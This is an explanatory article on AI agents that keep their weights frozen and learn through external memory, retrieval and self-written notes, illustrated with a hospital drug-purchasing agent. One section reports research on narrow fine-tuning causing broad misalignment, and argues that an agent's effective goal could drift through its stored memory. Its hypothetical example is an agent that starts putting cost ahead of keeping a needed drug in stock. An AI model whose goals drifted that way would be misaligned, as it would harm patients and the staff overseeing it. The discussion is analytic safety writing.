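# Updating an AI agent's knowledge through external memory and retrieval while its weights stay frozen

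## What it means to freeze a model and keep its knowledge outside

An AI agent built on a large language model can take in new knowledge without further training. Its developers leave the model unchanged after training and put new information in a store outside it, called external memory. Ordinary software then copies the relevant parts of the store into the text the model reads, a step called retrieval. The store can hold a company's price lists, a set of regulations or the agent's own notes on past jobs.

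Most agents in use today run on a fixed model. *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026), a paper on an agent that builds its own library of skills, gives the usual reason, which is that retraining takes large amounts of data and computing power. Another reason is safety. An agent that keeps learning might come to pursue goals other than those its owners assigned. Keeping the learning outside the model looks like a way to prevent that, though whether it works depends on how the model and its external memory work together.

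### Weights, training and context

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how it turns input into output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, put the number of weights at ten billion to a trillion. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

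Training starts from random weights. The network receives a stretch of text such as "The cat is on the" and predicts the next token. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap between the prediction and the token that came next. After billions of such steps, the network predicts text well enough to write it. Developers usually then fine-tune the same weights towards a different target. In one common method, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. Facts about the world and dispositions such as helpfulness or refusal therefore end up in the same set of numbers.

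A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change after training. Its context still changes. The context is all the text available to the model at one moment, including instructions, conversation, retrieved records and its own earlier output. A frozen model can learn a surprising amount from context alone. Millière and Buckner give the example of a context that contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by one more English sentence. The model continues the pattern and translates it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Because the weights don't change, the model loses the new ability when the examples are removed from its context.

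A model by itself only turns text into more text. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) defines an agent as an AI system that can interact with an environment. The software around the model, called the harness, makes this possible. It runs the searches or places the orders that the model's output calls for, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a harness into memory, skills (tools and pieces of code that the model can call) and protocols (system prompts, rule files and message formats). Developers, and often the agent itself, can edit all of these without changing the model's weights.

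### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital has an agent that buys its medicines. The agent's assigned goal, written at the top of its instructions, is to keep approved medicines in stock at the lowest cost. Its store holds price lists, contracts, the hospital's list of approved medicines, the purchasing rules and notes on earlier orders. On Monday, the day before the next antibiotics order is due, the regulator withdraws the licence of the supplier of the agent's cheapest antibiotics. The model finished training months earlier, so nothing in its weights reflects the withdrawal.

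The head pharmacist could put the news in three places. The quickest is the current context. She types a sentence into the running session, and the agent can act on it at once. But the sentence is lost when the session ends, so by Wednesday the purchasing agent could be ordering from the old supplier again. Samuel Knoche's essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The AI company Anthropic describes the same limit in a passage included in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, saying that each new session of a long-running agent starts with no memory of the earlier ones.

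She could instead write a record to the store, which outlasts the session. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial store where memories are files that developers can export, and a log shows which agent and session each one came from. An organisation can give its agents read-only access to one store and let them write to others. A record has no effect until retrieval brings it into the context, so the licence notice makes no difference if Tuesday's search misses it and returns the old price list.

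The hospital could instead have the model fine-tuned on text about the withdrawn licence. The fact would then be in the weights, so the model wouldn't need to search for it. Hou and colleagues rate this as the most stable form of recall, but also the one that takes the most resources to write. They find that as information moves from the weights to the store to the context, writing takes fewer resources and the content becomes easier to inspect, but recall becomes less stable and capacity shrinks. The withdrawal may be reversed within the month if the supplier wins its appeal, so fine-tuning looks like a poor choice here.

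The literature has several names for these places. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls information in outside stores nonparametric memory and information inside the network parametric, and it counts trained add-on modules as parametric. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish in-context, storage-based and parameter-based continual learning, with the weights fixed in the first two. They reserve "frozen" for a system that adapts in none of these ways, so in their scheme a model with fixed weights and a growing store is a system that learns.

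### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

The whole arrangement fits in one expression. The agent chooses its actions according to

π_θ(a | g, R(M, x), x)

Here a is an action, g is the text of the assigned goal, x is the current situation, M is the store, and R(M, x) is the records that retrieval selects from M for that situation. The weights are θ, and π_θ gives the probability of each action given everything to the right of the bar. In a frozen agent, θ stays constant while M changes.

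*Memento-Skills* uses a close relative of this formula, which spells out the part that retrieval plays:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

The sum runs over the records c in the store. μ is the probability that retrieval picks record c in situation s, and p_LLM is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading that record. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the store holds two records relevant to the Tuesday order, the old price list and the new licence notice. The model orders from the unlicensed supplier 95% of the time after reading the price list and 2% of the time after reading the notice. If retrieval picks the price list in 70% of cases and the notice in the rest, the chance of an illegal order is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 67%. If better retrieval picks the notice in 95% of cases, the chance drops to about 7% with the same model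 and the same store.

Fixing θ fixes the function from context to action probabilities, but the agent's behaviour can still change because the context can. The agent can change that context without human help. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent writes to its own store after each task, so the next version of M depends on the last situation, the action taken and the feedback received. Predicting such an agent's behaviour requires knowing the state of the store as well as the situation. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that persist across tasks, adds that even with a fixed model, an agent can alter the environment that supplies its later inputs. If the purchasing agent shifts its orders to a new supplier and that supplier then raises its prices, the higher prices enter the store as new facts.

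Freezing the weights rules them out as the cause when an agent's behaviour changes. Apart from the ordinary randomness of its output, any change comes from the goal text, the store, the retrieval method, some other part of the harness, or the situation. A person can open and read most of these. If everything else is the same, restoring last month's store also restores last month's action probabilities.

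### Reasons for the split

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents (2026)*, a survey, lists three practical problems with storing knowledge in a model's weights: the knowledge is hard to audit, because nobody can point to where a given fact is stored; it is hard to delete; and each new fact requires another round of fine-tuning. For these reasons, according to the survey, most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

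Training on new material can also damage knowledge and abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite tests on models of one to seven billion parameters in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on. They also cite a benchmark on which training on a series of new tasks eroded instruction-following and safety behaviour. Other work they cite found that part of the decline was a recoverable loss of alignment with the task, in which the underlying knowledge stayed intact.

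When the weights stay frozen, users get the same model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) treats retrieval and memory as safer than changing the weights, because someone can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead count an agent that writes to its own store among the systems that a release test soon stops describing accurately. Their view is more useful here because the hospital deploys the whole agent, including a store that changes every week.

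### Can learning shift an agent's goals?

The safety reason for the split comes from an argument about a much more distant future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), ask whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) could hold to one goal for millions of years. Storing the goal is easy, because error-correcting codes and spare copies can preserve a text almost indefinitely. But error correction guarantees only that data stay as written and that programs run correctly. It doesn't prevent unwelcome changes that result when a program correctly processes new data.

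An agent working in the world must learn new facts and revise its rules of thumb, or it will become incompetent. If its goals sit in a separate component, such as an explicit formula that scores outcomes, it can do this without changing its goals. Human values, however, seem more like a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought spread through the whole mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if an AI's goals have the same form, it is hard to be confident that learning would never shift them. They add that goals are usually stated in concepts whose meaning can change.

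The paper makes a careful argument that such shifts are possible. It also says that they could turn out to be exceptionally rare, and that an institution could contain them by resetting, supervising and retesting its systems. Its only example of general intelligence was humans.

Present-day language models offer some direct evidence that goals and knowledge are entangled in the weights. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it showed a broad range of concerning behaviour unrelated to code. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026). A narrow weight update can therefore change behaviour well outside the task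 it trains, but the result does not show that learning a neutral fact, such as the loss of a licence, would do anything similar, since insecure code is an example of bad conduct and a regulator's notice is not.

Freezing the weights keeps what the agent learns separate from its goals, which is why it looks like a remedy. Learning changes the memory M, while the goal text g and the dispositions that fine-tuning left in the weights θ stay the same. However, the retrieved records enter the same context as g, and one network processes both, so the records may still influence how the agent acts on g. The concern is therefore that the agent's effective goal, the objective that best explains its choices across situations regardless of its instructions, could drift even if g and θ don't change.

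*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the risks of agents that learn after deployment, mostly favours storing what they learn as text. It rates the risks as much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable, as changes to weights tend to be, whereas people can read a text file and remove it. It also warns that a memory bank shared between agents could carry values from one to another, and that an agent is easier to copy when its learning is stored in files.

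The remedy is best treated as a hypothesis with three parts, any of which could fail without the others.

Part of the idea is that a frozen model can learn enough from its external store. The lost licence is an easy case because it is a single fact that fits in a sentence. Learning about a new class of medicines with its own storage and handling rules is harder, and so is learning to negotiate well with suppliers.

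Freezing an agent's weights does not guarantee that its effective goal stays the same. Suppose that after a year a hospital purchasing agent's external memory is full of notes on money saved, and the agent begins to let an expensive but necessary drug run low. Nobody has changed the goal text or the weights, but the agent now puts cost ahead of supply.

The last is that the ongoing work is manageable. For as long as the agent is in service, it has to search its store and read the results before every order, and somebody at the hospital has to keep the records correct. The hospital has to compare this work with the work of updating the weights.

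## How retrieval brings stored text to a fixed model

The hospital's agent may have thousands of records. Before Tuesday's order, retrieval has to pick out the few about antibiotics and who may sell them. For several years the usual method was retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches the store once and gives the results to the model along with the question. Many agents now run their own searches, though often with the same underlying search technology.

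### One query, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into passages, because a whole contract would crowd the context with irrelevant clauses. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026), in *Keyword search is all you need*, built a commercial pipeline with 300-token passages that overlap by 20%. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate a sentence from the one that explains it.

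An encoder, a smaller neural network, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. Subramanian and colleagues used 1,024 numbers per passage. Training adjusts the encoder so that related texts get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The software then scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, which gives their inner product.

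This example of the calculation uses invented vectors of only two numbers. The agent's question, "Where can we order amoxicillin this week?", becomes (0.8, 0.6). The old price list is (0.96, 0.28), so it scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.94. The notice about the withdrawn licence is (0.28, 0.96) and scores 0.80. A manual for the vaccine fridge, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. The software keeps the k best passages, so the model receives only the price list if k is 1, and the licence notice as well if k is 2.

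Stores are often too big to score every passage, so an index finds the best matches approximately. Older systems matched words instead of vectors. The best-known word-matching formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, and more points for rare words. Vector search became the default after *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) found that vectors beat a BM25 system by 9 to 19 percentage points at getting a useful passage into the top 20.

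Vector search is fast because the passage vectors are computed in advance, but this means the encoder processes each passage without the question. Many pipelines therefore add a reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together to score the match more carefully. Reranking a whole store would be too slow, so the reranker scores only a shortlist. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, reranked the 20 best matches for each question. The average score over two datasets rose from 45.5 to 48.0 on a 100-point scale that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. It reached 49.5 when a language model first rewrote each question as a short passage that might answer it. For the hospital, a reranker might move the licence notice above the price list.

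Finally, the harness pastes the remaining passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer.

### Two early formulas

Lewis and colleagues, who gave RAG its name, did not paste all the passages into one prompt. Their system considered each passage separately and averaged the results:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. The formula has the same form as the one from *Memento-Skills* in the previous section, with answers in place of the agent's actions. Suppose two passages have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The overall probability of the right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Each passage's weight is proportional to the exponential of its inner product, so the first passage gets a weight of 0.7 if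 its inner product is about 0.85 higher than the second's.

Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the model together with the question encoder before testing whether a new store could update it without further training. They took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia as its store, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the store and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% or less. This is good early evidence that replacing the store can update simple facts without changing the weights.

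Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used a store at a much finer grain, to help predict each next word. They ran a trained model over a text collection. For every token, they saved the model's internal vector for the words before it, together with the token itself. To make a prediction, the system looks up the saved vectors closest to the current one and lets their tokens vote, with closer neighbours counting for more. It then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

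p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM

If the neighbours give a supplier's name probability 0.8, the model alone gives it 0.1 and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, almost three times the model's own probability.

A λ of 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. With that setting, the store cut the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word (lower is better), from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of 3 billion, outperformed a model trained on all 3 billion, with a perplexity of 13.73 against 15.17.

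The store helped less when the subject changed. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on novels and other books. Adding a store of books lowered this to 20.47, which closed a little over 60% of the gap to the 11.89 reached by a model trained on books. Perplexity measures next-word prediction, so these results give only a rough idea of how well a frozen model would do a new job.

### Agents that run their own searches

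A fixed pipeline chooses passages before the model starts to reason about the question, whereas an agent can look at what it has found and search again. Suppose the licence notice names the supplier but no medicines. A search for "amoxicillin" will miss it, but an agent that reads the price list, sees the supplier's name and searches for that name will find it.

*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft in which the model uses tools to retrieve stored text. One tool searches the whole store with up to five differently worded queries, another searches for words within one document, and a third opens a document at a chosen line. A fourth lets the model summarise its findings when the context fills up. The model can take up to 15 rounds of tool use, but it averaged fewer than five tool calls per question.

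On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take some reasoning to match with the right web page, a single search found 8.4% of the relevant pages in first place. The agent found 43.5% with GPT-5-mini and 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison overstates the agent's gain because Microsoft's search engine trades quality for speed. The best vector model found 27.8%, so 22 points is a fairer estimate of the gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search. On questions about company accounts, the agent with GPT-5-mini answered 92% correctly, and the same model answered 94% correctly when the researchers gave it the right page, so search was hardly a limitation there.

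Other comparisons show smaller gains, or none. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.2% of questions about a document collection when it ran its own keyword searches, and 78.6% with Google's ready-made retrieval service. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the service. Ferrazzi and colleagues found that an agent was slightly better than a fixed pipeline at rewording questions. It was worse than a reranker at improving the list of results, scoring 43.9 against 49.5. Their agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half the documents it then retrieved were the same as before, which limited what it could gain from repeated searching.

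Agents can also search text without vectors. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary command-line tools, chiefly grep, which returns every line that contains a given string. On the 830 hard research questions of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), this agent got 80.0% right, compared with 69.0% for the same model using a vector retriever, which it could also query many times. The advantage seems to come from close reading, because exact search lets an agent test a clue, read the lines around it and follow up a name.

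But the result depends on the size of the store. Li and colleagues tested a sample of 100 questions while adding unrelated documents to the collection. Doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000, accuracy was down to 37.5%, and the agent made an average of 122 tool calls per question. Grep returns every match, relevant or not, so a bigger store produces more irrelevant results. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) proposes using relevance scores to guide grep, which seems a sensible compromise.

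The harness that runs the search also matters. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the context, grep scored higher than vector search in all ten combinations of model and harness. But Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in one harness and 76.7% in another, a bigger difference than most of those between grep and vector search. GPT-5.4's score fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the harness wrote the results to a file that the model had to open.

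A second experiment in the same paper appears to repeat one of the first experiment's settings but reports 94.0% instead of 76.7%. In that second experiment, vector search also beat grep in the harness where Opus had done best. Most of the questions are about literal details such as dates and preferences, which favors exact matching. The evidence that grep is better than vector search is therefore weaker than its wins in every comparison of the first experiment suggest, but the evidence that the harness matters is strong.

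Two further comparisons favour simple storage with active search. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested eight purpose-built memory systems on five kinds of task, and an agent that managed plain text files ranked best overall. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post from the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that an agent searching the raw log of its own past events matched or beat specialised systems. He argues that this is because those systems condense experience before the next question is known, and so lose details that later matter.

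Many systems combine the approaches. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, loads one file of standing instructions at the start and searches for everything else when a task requires it. The hospital could likewise always keep the purchasing rules in the context and search the store for price lists and contracts when needed.

### What one vector per record cannot do

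Vector search has a mathematical limit as well. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a store of n records in which every possible set of k records is the right answer to some query. They require the right records to score higher than all the others by at least 2γ, a margin that protects the ranking against noise. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d (how many numbers each vector contains) must satisfy

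d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from n.

The proof starts with any two queries that have different right answers. Some record i belongs only to the first answer, and some record j only to the second. Record i must score at least 2γ above j for the first query and at least 2γ below j for the second, which is possible only if the two query vectors lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. Each of the C(n, k) queries has its own small ball, so C(n, k) can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d.

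A hospital with 1,000 records has 499,500 possible pairs of records. With γ at 0.1, the formula gives 13.1 / 2.4, or about 5.5, so the embeddings need at least six dimensions. Ordinary embeddings have hundreds or thousands. For sets of 1,000 records out of a million, the minimum is 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

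The theorem gives only a minimum, and real encoders fail much sooner. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, in which each document lists things that a person likes and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct documents among 50,000. The vector models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two.

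The theorem can't fully explain this, because the researchers showed that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version if an optimiser can place the vectors freely, and the models they tested had at least 1,024. Something about how encoders learn to represent text must also contribute. Extra training on similar examples hardly helped.

BM25 scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because it in effect has a separate dimension for every word. But when the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89%, while one leading vector model's fell by 39%. A purchasing agent would face both problems. It might need an unusual combination of records when it looks for suppliers that are licensed, hold stock and deliver at weekends, and it might search for "paracetamol" when the contract says "acetaminophen".

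Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents at once and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. A model that can read the records directly avoids the limit, as long as they fit in its context.

### Answers spread over many documents

Some questions need evidence from several documents. BrowseComp-Plus measured how much of that evidence a single search finds when the query is the complete question. The best vector retriever found 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five results and 47.7% in its top 100, while BM25 found 4.7% in its top 100. The clues in such questions describe things the searcher has yet to identify, so a document needed halfway through may differ greatly from the question in wording and even in meaning.

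Repeated search helps, but an agent can still miss key documents or answer incorrectly after finding them. Li and colleagues looked at 176 questions that their command-line agent answered correctly and the agent with a vector retriever got wrong. The retriever had found none of the key documents in 34 cases, only some of them in 83, and all of them in the other 59.

Irrelevant text makes it harder for a model to combine facts from different passages. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added such text to questions for GPT-4.1, by then an older model. As the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that required combining facts, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with an answer in one passage. Retrieving more passages as a precaution can therefore lower accuracy.

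### Accuracy in long contexts

Anthropic recommends giving a model the smallest set of useful tokens, even though many models now accept hundreds of thousands. It advises against approaches like skipping retrieval and putting a hospital's whole store in the context. It describes "context rot", a gradual loss of accuracy as the context grows. One cause it gives is that a model relates every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Another is that training data contains more short texts than long ones.

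Measurements from 2026 mostly support this. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents; for GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. One model showed no loss, so the decline isn't inevitable.

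*General Decision Models* (October 2026) found accuracy losses in the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, even though the models only had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Accuracy was lowest when the key sentence was near the middle of the context. Some of these tests used no more than 16,000 tokens, about the length of a long contract, so position can matter well before the context is full.

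*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest commercial models, including GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on contexts of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum when the answer was a fact written somewhere in the text, but did much worse when they had to work it out from the whole text. Some tasks asked for the final state after a long series of changes, such as how many coins each pile holds after many additions, removals and swaps. On three of these, the models were often no better than a naive guessing strategy.

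Other tasks in LEAPS required the models to learn a pattern, such as a chess player's style, from many examples. Performance sometimes rose at moderate context lengths but tended to fall in long contexts, even though more examples should make the pattern easier to learn. Many models again barely beat the naive strategies, especially at forecasting.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. The models did well on several tasks at 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. A high score for finding one sentence in a long text therefore doesn't reliably show that a model can use the rest of it.

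The purchasing agent should find it easy to look up a phone number in a year of correspondence, but these models did badly on tasks like working out today's price from an original contract and 60 amendments. LEAPS told the models not to solve such tasks with code, but a deployed agent could write a short program to apply the amendments in order. The agent could avoid the calculation if it or a member of staff kept an up-to-date record of the price.

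## How agents write and revise their own memory

Staff could keep the hospital's price records up to date, but many agents now write and update their own records. Suppose a saline delivery due on Monday arrives on Wednesday. The agent can note the delay or ignore it. If the agent writes a note, the harness has to store the note and load it before a later order, and eventually the agent or a staff member has to correct or delete it.

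An agent manages its store by sending the harness requests to create, read, update or delete files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a version in which the files stay on the developer's own infrastructure. MemGPT (2023) was an early design that gave a model this kind of control. According to Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), it borrowed its structure from computer operating systems, which move data between fast working memory and slower disks. The agent controlled which text stayed in its context and which went to external storage, such as an archive. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that combining file-based memory with software that clears old material from the context improved performance on an internal test of multi-step search by 39%.

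Other systems write memories for the agent. Kumar describes one called Mem0, whose harness sends each new conversation turn to a separate model. That model reduces the turn to standalone facts and drops the original wording. Many products combine the two methods, with the agent making small updates while it works and a longer clean-up running when it is idle.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) looks at how Claude, the company's family of models, writes and revises its memory. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Anthropic counts as memory only the knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. This definition excludes in-context learning, changes to the weights, and compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part of a conversation to free space in its context. It also excludes a price list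 that the head pharmacist uploads, so it is narrower than external memory.

### Forms of record

The late saline delivery could enter the store in several forms.

| Form | What the hospital's agent might store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The order, the messages and the delivery scan, word for word | It grows with every session, and the agent has to find and interpret the relevant part each time |
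| Short note | "Saline due Monday came Wednesday" | It omits details that may matter later |
| Linked wiki page | A page on the supplier, with its delivery history, prices and links to contracts | It takes work to build and maintain |
| Stored procedure | Steps for a late delivery: check stock, phone the supplier, then use the reserve supplier | It may not suit a new situation |
| Executable code | A script that brings orders forward when a supplier's average delay passes one day | It runs as written even when its assumptions no longer hold |

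PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's article, describes several of these forms as layers. The bottom layer is transcripts, kept as evidence. Above it are notes drawn from the transcripts, then a wiki that connects the notes by topic, and at the top a short text that is added to the context at the start of every session.

A post from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a wiki design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the agent can read the raw sources but never changes them. It uses them to write a set of interlinked pages, following a separate file of rules that keeps the pages consistent. The blog alexop.dev divides an agent's memory into the current context, facts, past events and procedures, and shows that Claude Code keeps all of them as ordinary files and commands. When a procedure is stored as a script,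 staff can test it before the agent relies on it.

The form of a record affects what an agent can do with it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026) tested memory systems on 100 scenarios in which the agent had to apply a remembered rule or pattern that the question never mentioned. Systems that store separate facts did best at applying rules. A system that stores summaries of whole blocks of conversation did best at continuing a pattern, such as a style of writing, because splitting a conversation into facts discards the form of the pattern. No design did best at both, so the purchasing agent probably needs more than one kind of record.

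### Deciding what to keep

An agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what its later tasks will be, so it has to predict what will be useful. When it stores a rule, it expects the same situation to come up again, and when it stores a checked fact, it expects to use that fact in a later session without rechecking it.

Anthropic tested this judgement with *Pokémon Red*, a long video game that takes navigation and planning. Each model had a folder where it could read and write notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. It kept a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. The game state kept changing, so the notes went out of date and the model spent more and more effort on its files. Around that point it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it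 created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

The newer Fable 5 had earned four badges by the same stage. 机器之心 counts nine files in Fable 5's memory, as does 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. Lorica (2026) counts ten in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*. The tenth is probably global.md, which 机器之心 lists separately from the other nine. It held the current goals, plans for coming battles and the model's own rules for using its memory. Fable 5 left out its money and position, which the screen showed every turn, and kept routes, plans and rules that it had tested. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, also kept a small set of notes and finished the game.

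These models differ in far more than their note-taking, so we can't conclude from these runs that a small memory caused the faster progress. But in Sonnet 3.7's last steps, record-keeping clearly crowded out work on the task. The hospital's agent doesn't need to note today's stock level, which the stock system already shows, but its reason for changing suppliers is worth noting because it may not be recorded anywhere else.

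A second experiment used the database task from a benchmark called Continual Learning Bench. The model answered a series of questions by querying a database, and each question began a fresh session. After each answer the model learned the correct one and could write to a folder that later sessions could read. To learn from a mistake, it had to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and store the result as a rule. 机器之心 describes how far each generation got:

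- Sonnet 4.6 reached the guessing stage, and left scattered files of untested guesses.
- Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections to the wrong ones.
- Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process. Most of its entries gave a rule, the grounds for believing it, earlier answers and warnings about traps.

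Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed it. PyTorchKR reports that memory raised the average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5 started lower, at 0.564, and reached about the same level, so it gained more from its notes than the newer models did.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly improved when told only that they had a memory folder, but they lost most of that gain when the instructions allowed notes only on failures. Sonnet 4.6 needed more help because it answered without reading its notes more than half the time. Its score almost doubled when the instructions told it to read them first and to test its guesses explicitly. Nine times out of ten, Sonnet 5 read its notes first without being reminded. A hospital with an older model should therefore spell out how to use the memory, but detailed rules could make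 a newer model perform worse.

### Loading a note

Before the next saline order, the agent can search for its note about the late delivery, or the harness can load the note automatically. Automatic loading can miss the note the agent needs. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six records before it had seen the task. The right rule was among the six on only 40 (26%) of the 154 occasions when it was available.

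If a note is loaded into the context at the start of every session, the agent does not need to search for it or know that it exists. However, every session then uses tokens on the note and includes any mistake in it. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which act as an index to the rest of its memory. Its documentation warns that the model follows long instruction files less reliably.

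A model may not apply a rule even after it has been loaded. In Zhang's tests, the summary-based system often retrieved the right rule, but the model failed to act on it. Presenting the rule more prominently closed most of the gap. For the purchasing agent, a warning about an unreliable supplier may work better at the top of the context than halfway down a page of delivery history.

### Guesses that become facts

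Suppose the agent explains the late delivery by writing "The saline supplier does not deliver on Mondays", when the true cause was a closed road. Within one session, a wrong guess might cause one bad decision. Once in the store, it can affect every later order. The expected value of the note is

V = n · [q·b − (1 − q)·h]

where n is the number of later sessions that use it and q is the probability that it is true. The benefit in each session if it is true is b, and the harm if it is false is h. Take invented numbers: a true note saves an hour of staff time per order, and a false one wastes five. If the guess has a 70% chance of being right, each use costs 0.8 hours on average, which adds up to 16 hours over 20 orders. Suppose a phone call to the supplier confirms the note and raises its chance of being right to 98%. The same 20 orders now save 17.6 hours. Reuse multiplies the harm of a bad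 note as much as the benefit of a good one, so the check is worth most before the agent stores anything.

The formula assumes the error is equally likely to survive each session. In practice, a wrong note can make its own correction less likely. If the agent stops ordering for Monday delivery, it will never see the punctual Monday delivery that would disprove the note.

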